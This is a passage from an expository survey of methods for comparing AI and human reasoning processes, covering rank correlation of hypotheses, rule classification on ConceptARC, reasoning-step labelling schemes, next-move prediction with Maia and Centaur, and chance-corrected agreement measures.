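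Tau has a worse problem when the lists contain different hypotheses. Suppose the machine generates 4 × 6 (A), 4 + 20 (E), 3 × 8 (B) and 30 − 6 (F). Only A and B are on both lists, and A comes before B in each. Tau for the shared hypotheses is therefore 1.00, the maximum, although half of the machine's hypotheses never occurred to the person. If the lists shared only one hypothesis, there would be no pairs to compare and tau would be undefined.

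One remedy is to treat every hypothesis that a solver didn't mention as coming after all those it did. The two lists together contain six different hypotheses, which make 15 pairs. Eight pairs are now in the same order and five are in opposite orders. The other two (C with D, and E with F) can't be compared, because one of the solvers mentioned neither hypothesis in the pair. Tau drops to (8 − 5)/15, or 0.20.

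This is more sensible, but it can rate a machine that considered all of the person's hypotheses as less like the person than a machine that considered none of them. Two four-item lists with nothing in common would score −0.57, whereas two lists with the same four items in reverse order would score −1.00. It is safer to report both the overlap between the lists (here 2/6) and tau for the hypotheses they share, and to ignore tau when they share only two or three.

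### Deciding whether two rules are the same

All these scores assume that the investigator can tell when two solvers have the same hypothesis. This is easy when the hypothesis is 4 × 6, but it takes judgement when the hypothesis is a rule in ordinary language. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, faced this problem with ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) had to give the finished grid and the rule behind it. The human grids and rules came from an earlier study of the same puzzles.

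The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that expressed the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, those that fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and those that didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person and Claude both gave this rule in slightly different words. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This also worked for every example, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

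When the models received the grids as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Although o3 was slightly more accurate than people, with 75.6% of grids correct against 73%, its correct answers were more often based on a rule other than the intended one.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids. If those were all unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as for o3. This is very unlikely, but the human figure is probably somewhat higher than 7%. The earlier study collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so there is nothing to compare with the models' mistaken hypotheses.

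The format of the puzzles may also explain part of the gap. People saw coloured pictures, while in this condition the models saw tables of numbers. A rule that sorts colours by their code numbers would never occur to someone who couldn't see the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the text version would use similar shortcuts. Their main argument, which is only that a high score on the text version isn't evidence of human-like abstraction, doesn't depend on this. But whether both solvers were given the same problem matters a great deal when measuring process similarity.

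When the models were given pictures instead, they often found the right rule but couldn't apply it. With Python available, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% and the correct grid for 5.8%. Comparing only the grids would have missed cases where the models agreed with people about the rule.

Four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules and agreed in about 85% of cases, so the three groups are reasonably reliable. When each model did 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, so one run is weak evidence of how a model approaches a particular puzzle. The overall proportion of rules in each group hardly changed between runs.

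This method also captures only each solver's final hypothesis. A person who saw the answer at once and a person who rejected three other rules first would have identical records. Comparing hypothesis order on these puzzles would require collecting the rejected rules as well.

### Labelling each step by its kind

Matching individual hypotheses is slow and only works when two solvers have done the same problem, while labels for kinds of reasoning step, such as "planning" or "checking", apply to any problem. Li, Kargupta and colleagues made the largest comparison of this type, using a vocabulary of 28 elements. Most of their model traces have no human counterpart, but they gave 30 problems to both people and 15 of the models, which produced 450 model traces to compare with the human transcripts. Ten of the problems were ordinary word problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten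 were open-ended cases. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 elements were more common there, even after adjusting for length. Two of the exceptions, both more common in people, were context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances) and self-awareness (assessing one's knowledge and abilities). In one problem about a friend who is slow to answer texts, the person talked about feeling hurt and why prompt replies mattered to her, while a model called Olmo analysed the situation that "the user" had described.

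The length adjustment is mild because it divides by the logarithm of each trace's length. In this example, the model wrote 744 words and the person spoke 285, but the logarithm of 744 is only 17% larger than that of 285. The human transcripts also leave out routine steps, so they probably understate how often people used most of the elements.

People also got many more of the problems wrong, which is a bigger complication. The published averages imply that about 38% of the human traces led to a correct answer, compared with about 80% of the model traces. Comparing all the traces therefore partly compares human failures with model successes. The table gives the average scores (out of 2) with and without the incorrect traces.

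| Element | People, all | Models, all | People, correct only | Models, correct only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Sequential organization | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |

Some of the apparent difference between people and models reflects whether their answers are right or wrong. Among correct traces, models show slightly more self-awareness than people, their lead in logical coherence nearly disappears, and their lead in sequential organization (putting steps in order) falls from 67% to 26%.

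The "correct" category may also be biased. When a problem had no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If people's answers to the open-ended cases were graded this way, they could lose marks for leaving out what a language model would say.

One difference between people and models isn't affected by the mix of right and wrong answers. People's coherence score fell from 1.81 when they were right to 1.02 when they were wrong, while the models' score fell by only 0.18. A model's trace can apparently stay fluent and consistent while its reasoning fails. On open-ended problems, people checked their work about as much as on the word problems and paid more attention to their goals and their own limits, while models did less of all three. The researchers suggest that models learned to check themselves by training on problems with verifiable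 answers, which would explain why they do it less when answers can't be verified.

### Comparing the order of labels

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also studied the order of reasoning elements by recording whether the passage showing one element followed, contained or coincided with the passage showing another. They then summarised many traces as a path of up to seven elements. To build the typical path, they started with the most common opening element and repeatedly followed the most frequent link to an element not yet included. Models most often opened with forward chaining, reasoning from the known facts towards the goal. It came first in 45% of their traces on diagnosis problems. The path most associated with success began instead with selective attention, picking out the relevant details.

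On the 30 shared problems, the successful paths for people and for models had five of their seven elements in common. Both may simply be doing what the problems require, so this isn't strong evidence that they reason in the same way. A path assembled from the most frequent links between steps may also not match any individual solver's reasoning. If most solvers go from planning to calculating, and most of those who calculate then check, the path will include all three steps even if most of the solvers who planned did not check.

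The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed an older set of labels in the 1980s from videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring, in which solvers assess their progress. Schoenfeld concluded that performance depended on both how much people knew and how well they managed that knowledge. Many students picked an approach quickly and stuck with it, whereas mathematicians kept reconsidering theirs.

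Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied these labels, plus one for giving the answer, to 15 models working on 100 very hard competition problems. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences, after agreeing with human annotators on 86% of 7,067 test sentences. The models that reason at length mostly followed the same pattern. They read and analysed at the start, did most of their calculation in the middle, and verified more and more towards the end.

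The transitions between labels were more informative. In 500 traces from five of these models, correct answers were more common when monitoring or fresh analysis came straight after exploration. They were less common when the model went directly from exploring to verifying or answering, or spent a large share of the trace exploring. This resembles the pattern in Schoenfeld's students, but it doesn't measure similarity to people, because no people attempted these problems. Measuring that would require labelling human transcripts of the same problems by the same rules and comparing the two tables of transitions.

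Comparing the order of hypotheses or the kinds of reasoning step would require the same type of record from the person and the model. Exploration took up about 9% of the full traces of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, but only about 1% of the responses of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning is hidden. Li, Fan and colleagues found that the visible responses of models with hidden reasoning looked much like those of models that don't reason at length. Similarly, a student's neat final solution contains few signs of the exploration that led to it. Comparing a person's spoken thoughts with a model's finished answer would make the model look far more direct than the person, however much the model had explored before answering.

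### When two sets of labels disagree

Every set of labels merges things that another keeps apart. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) used the taxonomy's six levels of thinking: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They point out that Schoenfeld's labels count both repeating a question word for word and working out what it is asking as reading, whereas Bloom's taxonomy separates them into remembering and understanding. Conversely, Bloom's taxonomy counts both recalling the question and recalling a useful theorem as remembering, whereas Schoenfeld's labels separate them into reading and analysing.

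These choices can affect which solvers look alike. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate its output, a process called distillation. Li, Kargupta and colleagues compare two solvers by adding up the absolute differences between the percentages they devote to each label and dividing by two. The result is the share of reasoning that would have to move to another label to make the two profiles identical. Applying this measure to the percentages in the two studies gives the following differences from DeepSeek-R1.

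| Distilled model | Schoenfeld's labels | Bloom's levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 7% | 6% |

With Schoenfeld's labels, the two distilled models are about equally close to the original, and Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that distillation preserves the structure of reasoning regardless of model size. With Bloom's levels, the larger distilled model is nearly twice as far from the original as the smaller one, mainly because it spends more of its steps applying procedures. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect of distillation depends on model size.

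The labels may not be the only cause, because the Bloom study also used easier problems on the whole and counted steps, while the Schoenfeld study measured the amount of text. Unreliable coding is an unlikely explanation, because the automatic labels in the Bloom study matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other.

The profile also depends on the unit of coding. Li, Fan and colleagues labelled each sentence, which can split one thought into several steps. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues had a language model divide each trace where the type of thinking seemed to change. This follows the reasoning more closely, but a different model might place the divisions elsewhere. Their human annotators checked only the labels, and one author separately inspected the divisions in 50 samples.

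### Comparing remarks by their meaning

Sentence embeddings, which turn each remark into a list of numbers, avoid the need for labels. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* used them on 630 remarks by ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 was prompted to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The prompt contained either the student's previous remark alone or that remark plus the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback. The similarity between the model's remark and the student's is about 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

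The average similarity was only 0.16 with the shorter prompt and 0.19 with the longer one. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same point in a problem. The study could have made a rough estimate by comparing its ten students with each other. Many of the students' remarks were also very short. One student said just "Two atoms", while the model's version was a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem. The two would probably score low on similarity even if the student had the same solution in mind.

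The researchers also measured how closely each remark followed from what came before by comparing its embedding with that of the preceding context. The model's remarks were closer to their context than the students' were, by 0.22 with the shorter prompt and 0.44 with the longer one. Students jump between ideas, ask for hints and leave thoughts unfinished, whereas the model produced smooth explanations. The extra information in the longer prompt made the model's remarks slightly more similar to the students' but doubled the gap in coherence. Judged by the similarity score alone, the longer prompt would seem only to have made the model more like a student.

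The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its predictions averaged 69% with the shorter prompt and 83% with the longer one. The overestimates fell to 6 and 20 percentage points when the model had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, was also too coherent and too optimistic.

The prompts asked for a novice's next remark but didn't describe how novices talk, so the results concern the models' default behaviour. Models asked for short, hesitant remarks might well score higher on all these measures. But they would then be copying the way students speak, and an embedding of a single remark can't show whether a model also made the students' mistakes or considered their ideas in the same order.

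## Predicting a person's next step

In the chemistry study, GPT-4.1 had to produce a student's next remark. Predictions like this are hard to score because a student can word the same thought in many ways. Scoring is much easier when each step is a chess move or a button press. The investigator shows a model everything a person has done so far and asks what the person will do next. The investigator then shows the model the person's real step, whether or not the model predicted it, and asks for the one after that. *Next-step agreement* is how often the model predicts the step correctly.

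The person in the Game of 24 example went through S D E S A B G, so there are six steps to predict. To score the two machines, we need to know what they would do in states they never reached, as well as their own trajectories. Suppose Machine 1, if placed in state D, would go to E and then back to S, as the person did. It wrongly predicts A for the first step, but the investigator then places it in D and it gets the other five steps right. Suppose also that Machine 2, if placed in state A, would go to B. Its only mistake is to predict C when the person went to A. Both machines score 5/6.

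Next-step agreement counts only one error against Machine 1 for missing the person's false start, whereas its edit distance from the person was 3. Machine 1 would never try 4 + 6 on its own. It predicts the rest of the false start only because the investigator keeps returning it to the person's actual steps.

### Match rate and log-likelihood

The simplest score is the *match rate*, the share of steps where the model's first choice was what the person did. It can be misleading when people differ. Suppose that in another group playing the same game, 50% of people start with 4 × 6, 30% with 2 − 1 and 20% with 4 + 6. A model that always predicts 4 × 6 will match half of them, but a model that picks each opening exactly as often as the group does will match only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

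*Log-likelihood* scoring avoids this problem by using the probability the model gives to each possible step. Researchers usually report the average negative log-likelihood, or loss:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) / *t*

Here *t* is the number of steps, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the step the person actually took. A loss of 0 means the model was certain of every step and always right. In the group above, a model that gives the three openings their true probabilities has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives 90% to 4 × 6 and 5% to each of the others has the same match rate but an average loss of 1.55.

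One overconfident mistake can greatly increase the loss. Suppose both machines give a probability of 0.9 to each of the five steps they predict correctly. If Machine 1 gives 0.3 to the step it misses and Machine 2 gives 0.01, their losses are 0.29 and 0.86. A model that gives the person's step a probability of 0 has an infinite loss, however well it predicts the other steps.

A loss is easier to interpret as a typical probability, which is *e* to the power of minus the loss. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the person's steps. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three, so losses from tasks with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

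### Letting the model run alone

In a free-running test, the model continues from its own earlier steps instead of the person's. A model can be good at predicting next steps and still rarely reproduce a whole path. If each step independently has a 50% chance of matching, the model will reproduce a 20-step path about once in a million runs. At 90% per step, it will do so about once in eight runs. A 50% chance of reproducing the whole path requires about 96.6% per step.

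Failing to reproduce one person's path exactly isn't a serious fault in a model, since another person would probably fail too. Researchers therefore usually run the model many times and check whether its paths share the features of people's paths.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a gambling task in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain why this second test matters. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. Halfway through, the machines swap payout rates without warning. People notice after several trials and switch. Suppose a person chooses the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A model that always predicts the last choice again gets 98 of the 99 predictions right. When it runs alone, it chooses the same machine 100 times, so it never shows the response to the swap that the task is meant to measure.

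### Predicting chess moves

Chess suits next-step prediction because websites record enormous numbers of games, along with a rating of each player's strength. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues used games from the site Lichess to develop Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a person will make. They tested it on nine groups of players rated from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. The site's average rating was 1525. They left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

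The researchers compared Maia with two ordinary chess engines, which try to find the best move. Stockfish searches ahead and evaluates positions using rules that human experts developed. Leela combines search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The table shows each version's highest match rate and the group for which it occurred.

| Version | Players it predicted best | Match rate |
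| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weak version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strong version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

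Chess sites often give weaker players a fair game by limiting how far ahead Stockfish can search. Every version predicted stronger players' moves better than weaker players' moves, which suggests that limiting the search doesn't make Stockfish play like a weaker person. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version available generally predicted moves best. Between depths 11 and 15, the share of moves predicted correctly hardly changed, although the deeper versions play considerably better.

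Strength made a much bigger difference to Leela. Its early versions played almost at random and matched few human moves, while its strongest version matched more than any version of Stockfish. But no version of Leela was much better at predicting players of one level than players of another. One intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An engine can therefore win about as often as a person without making the same moves. All the models did better in positions with only one good move, so some of a strong engine's agreement with people probably comes from moves that are easy for both to find.

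Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela, but learned from human games instead of games against itself. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Each version's match rate was highest near the level it had trained on and lower for weaker or stronger players. Even the lowest rate, 46% when the 1900 version predicted 1100-rated players, equaled the best result from either engine. Maia's advantage over Leela extended to predicting serious mistakes.

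Maia doesn't search. Adding a small search lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though searching is essential to Leela's strength. People may still look ahead, because a network can learn which moves they choose after looking ahead without doing so itself. Giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its match rate by about 3 points, which suggests that a person's next move depends partly on how the position arose.

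The original Maia needed a separate version for each skill level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced these with one model that takes account of both players' ratings, and reported better predictions than every earlier version across most of the range from good moves to bad ones. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) used Maia as its baseline. Its full title claims a 25% improvement but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. Starting from a match rate of 52%, a relative improvement would give 65%, while 25 percentage points would give 77%.

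### Centaur

Centaur is an attempt to predict many kinds of behaviour, whereas Maia predicts one. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and categorization tasks, into ordinary text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on this dataset. They adjusted a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained the model only on the words that recorded people's responses.

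The first test of Centaur used the 10% of participants left out of its training. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for the individual tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the participants' actual responses. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit a psychological model to each participant's early choices and then test it on the same person's later ones. Here, each psychological model used the same settings for every new participant, while Centaur could adapt to each one because its prompt contained everything that person had done so far.

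Predicting new people's behaviour in a familiar experiment is also easier than predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar one. Binz and colleagues therefore tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in its training data.

| New experiment | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Psychological model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar task with a different story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
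| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The first of these was the two-step task. In the version used for training, a player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may or may not give treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same rules. Centaur's loss of 0.51 means that it typically assigned a probability of 60% to the choice a person made, against 54% for the psychological model and 50% for random guessing. This still leaves a lot of people's behaviour unpredicted. The logic problems are better evidence of generalization, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

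Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's predictions were less certain for choices that people took longer to make. Its uncertainty accounted for more of the variation in response times than Llama's or the psychological models' did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned by predicting choices, so the result may not be an independent check on the process. People tend to take longer over choices on which they are divided, so a model with accurate probabilities should predict response times too. The test did not include Centaur's own computing time.

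### Running Centaur on its own

Binz and colleagues let Centaur run alone in three experiments. In the horizon task, a player sees the results of four assigned choices between two slot machines, then gets either one or six free choices. People tend to explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to people's 52.8, and Binz and colleagues report that it explored in a similar way. In the two-step task, its runs varied as people's did. In some runs it repeated choices that had earned rewards, in some it chose based on where each spaceship in the task usually went, and in others it mixed the two.

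The third experiment tested whether Centaur shared a human limitation. Participants had watched simple economic games and predicted the moves of human players much better than those of artificial ones. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant the model had picked up on things that matter for human cognition. The result is good evidence that Centaur doesn't find every pattern equally easy. However, a model trained on millions of human choices might have acquired this bias in a different way than people do.

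Namazova and colleagues were more sceptical after running their own tests. In the gambling task where the payout rates swap, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama but responded more weakly to the swap when it ran alone. In some runs it chose the same machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted less well, but the way it adapted looked more like the data. The test shows that a model can be better at predicting the next choice and still match the data less well when it runs alone. It doesn't directly show how human-like either model is, because the data came from a simple learning model, not people.

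They used human data for the horizon task, and their results conflict with those of Binz and colleagues. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model did, but its own behaviour did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, and its share of good choices did not increase as much over the six free choices as people's did. Part of the disagreement could come from the measures, because a player who explores first and then chooses well can earn the same average reward as one who is moderately successful throughout. This doesn't explain why Binz and colleagues also found similar exploration, so the question needs a test in which both groups apply the same measures to the same runs.

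Namazova and colleagues' last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. The player has to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, then adapt when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking with the old rule and by abandoning the right one. A specialized model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at behaving like people.

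Researchers still disagree about whether Centaur can stand in for human participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the data that models like Centaur generate as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, and proposes using them to develop new theories. But it recommends continually checking the simulated data against data from people the model hasn't seen. Namazova and colleagues' results suggest that these checks should include free-running behaviour, since a model can pass a next-step test and still fail to reproduce the effect being studied.

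### Can other models do as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether Centaur's predictions required special training on human behaviour. They gave five general-purpose language models instructions for the two-step task and used retrieval, in which software looks up relevant information in a file and adds it to the model's prompt. The test was part of LAPITHS, their framework for assessing claims that AI systems think like people. The table compares the best-performing models with the results Binz and colleagues published.

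| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 | 58% |
| Psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed | 0.669 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed | 0.688 | 50% |
| Random guessing | 0.693 | 50% |

Llama 4 Maverick's loss was close to Centaur's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.095), but in a sample of 300 decisions this is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. The other four models did significantly worse than Centaur.

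Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the losses aren't strictly comparable. Binz and colleagues took Centaur's probabilities directly from the model. The newer models ran on services that didn't consistently provide probabilities, so Da Pelo and colleagues asked for each choice 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0. At this setting a model should nearly always give its most likely answer, so variation between answers may not reflect how uncertain the model was.

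A more serious problem is that the retrieval file listed, for each trial, which aliens would give treasure, and the instructions told the models to base their choices on this information. Human participants had to learn from experience which aliens were worth choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from the file, the two models they retested did little better than random guessing.

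The experiment shows that a model can get a loss similar to Centaur's by using information that no participant had, so a similar loss doesn't have to come from a similar process. It therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model could predict people as well as Centaur when given the same information. Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to this analysis.

The dispute also concerns brain activity. Binz and colleagues found that training on human choices made Centaur's internal states better at predicting brain scans of people doing the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. The best model's pattern across the regions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human data, but its instructions included an example of such a pattern. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the models may have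 partly reproduced the example, and that the result isn't comparable with Centaur's.

### What good predictions are useful for

*Centaur: A model without a theory* values the Psych-101 dataset but disputes that Centaur contributes to a theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur proposes no mechanism, and that its method could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not it came from people. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a model of human cognition, but conclude that the next step is to turn it into a unified theory.

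Centaur's low loss shows that people's choices contain regularities that can be predicted from the task and their earlier choices. An existing theory that predicts the same choices less well is missing something. Binz and colleagues used this comparison to improve a theory of how people choose between two products when four experts of differing reliability have rated them.

Binz and colleagues first asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This fitted the data better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new theory didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured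 it.

The researchers changed the theory so that people weigh the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties. The theory's score on a standard measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters fell from 181.7 to 71.7. Lower scores are better, and Centaur's was 72.5. The revised theory was as accurate as Centaur and much easier to understand. But they had developed it by examining these same choices, so a test on new participants would be stronger evidence. They used Centaur's predictions to find where the first theory was wrong, but had to work out the explanation themselves.

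## Deciding whether a similarity score is high

Random guessing between two options always gives a loss of 0.69, so the losses in the previous section have a reference point, but scores for whole routes do not. Machine 2's edit distance from the person is 0.14, and the agent that Chi and colleagues built for Windows tasks had an average distance of 0.511 from people, but we can't tell from either number alone whether the similarity is high. An investigator also needs to know how similar to people a solver would look if it shared only the task with them, and how similar people are to each other.

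### Agreement that the task forces

All successful solvers share the start and the goal, so even a solver who finds (6 + 2) × (4 − 1) and shares no other state with Machine 1 has an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33, with it. This minimum falls as routes get longer. Two 20-state routes that share only the start and the goal overlap by 2/38, or 0.05, so a score of 0.33 is much stronger evidence of similarity on a long problem than on a short one.

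For most measures, the investigator has to estimate the floor by running comparison solvers. The simplest makes as many moves as the machine did, picking legal moves at random, like the random agent in Wurgaft and colleagues' study. With only positive whole numbers allowed, the Game of 24 example has 23 possible first calculations, and only two of them (4 + 6 and 4 × 6) lead to a state the person visited. A random solver that makes one attempt, like Machine 1, will therefore usually match the person only on S, for an edit distance of 6/7 (0.86). One that starts again halfway, like Machine 2, will usually match on both S's, for a distance of 5/7 (0.71). If the machine's route succeeded, keeping only the random runs that also succeed is fairer. This raises the floor, because there are few ways to reach 24.

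Beating a random solver is easy, so a second comparison solver should look for the shortest solution. Machine 1 takes three calculations, the fewest possible. Any shortest-solution solver that happened to make the same calculations in the same order would also get a distance of 0.43 from the person, so this score is no evidence that Machine 1 resembles the person in anything but efficiency. Machine 2's false start is more informative because a shortest-solution solver would never make it.

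A third type of solver knows the rules and the goal but has never seen a person play. The chess engine Leela is close to this, and its best match rate was only about seven percentage points below Maia's. A strong player would therefore have had most of Maia's agreement with people anyway. Such a solver is hard to build from a language model, because language models are trained on text full of people's reasoning.

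*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used a planning program for comparison, giving it the same tasks and capabilities as human players. The planner's paths differed substantially from people's, whatever the capabilities. This suggests that people had considerable freedom in choosing a path, which makes agreement with their paths more meaningful.

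### Correcting for chance

Once there is an estimate of the floor, the usual way to take it into account is the formula for Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two people classifying the same items:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. To apply the formula to edit distances, we first subtract them from 1. Machine 1's agreement is 0.57 with a floor of 0.14, so the formula gives 0.50. Machine 2's agreement is 0.86 with a floor of 0.29, so the formula gives 0.80.

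*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used kappa to compare people with image-recognition networks. Its measure, *error consistency*, is based on how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong about the same picture. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

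People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with each other well beyond chance, and agreement among the 16 networks was even higher. But agreement between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the pictures with conflicting textures, apparently because the pictures that were difficult for the networks were different from those that were difficult for people.

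*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that kappa doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy. If one observer never makes a mistake, kappa is 0 however accurate the other is. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies can't have a kappa above about 0.56, even if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. Kappa is easier to interpret when two observers are equally accurate. We would then expect a kappa of 0.5 if one copied half of the other's responses and answered the rest independently.

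The same correction applies to steps. If a person and a machine each click 70% of the time and type 30% of the time, they will choose the same type of action at 58% of steps by chance, so an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of only 0.29. This calculation assumes that steps are independent, but they aren't, because people usually click on a text box before typing in it. A better baseline might be the machine's agreement with records of people doing a different task, since those records have the usual human pattern of clicking and typing.

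### How much people differ

Perfect agreement is the wrong target, since people don't agree perfectly with each other. Chi and colleagues used the disagreement between people as their reference point. They compared four agents, all based on GPT-5.4, with 339 recordings of people who had completed the 43 tasks, usually eight people per task. For each task, they calculated a *human-normalized gap*:

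gap = average agent–human distance / average human–human distance

A gap of 1 means that the agent differs from people as much as people differ from each other.

| Agent | Average distance from people | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COGENT, their own agent | 0.511 | 2.02 |
| Standard agent | 0.595 | 2.20 |
| Agent prompted to act like a user | 0.612 | 2.15 |
| The same, choosing by majority vote among five proposals | 0.532 | 1.89 |

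All four agents were about twice as far from people as people were from each other, and the differences among the agents were not statistically significant. The last agent is an important control because it called the language model about as often as COGENT did. Its distance from people wasn't significantly different from COGENT's, so COGENT's advantage over the two simpler agents may come from extra computation instead of its human-inspired modules. However, COGENT did better than all three on another measure, the overall mix of action types.

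Dividing 0.511 by the average distance between people, 0.344, gives 1.49, not 2.02. Chi and colleagues got 2.02 by calculating a ratio for each task and then averaging the ratios. An invented example with two tasks shows how much the two methods can differ.

| | People from each other | Agent X from people | Agent Y from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
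| Average distance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
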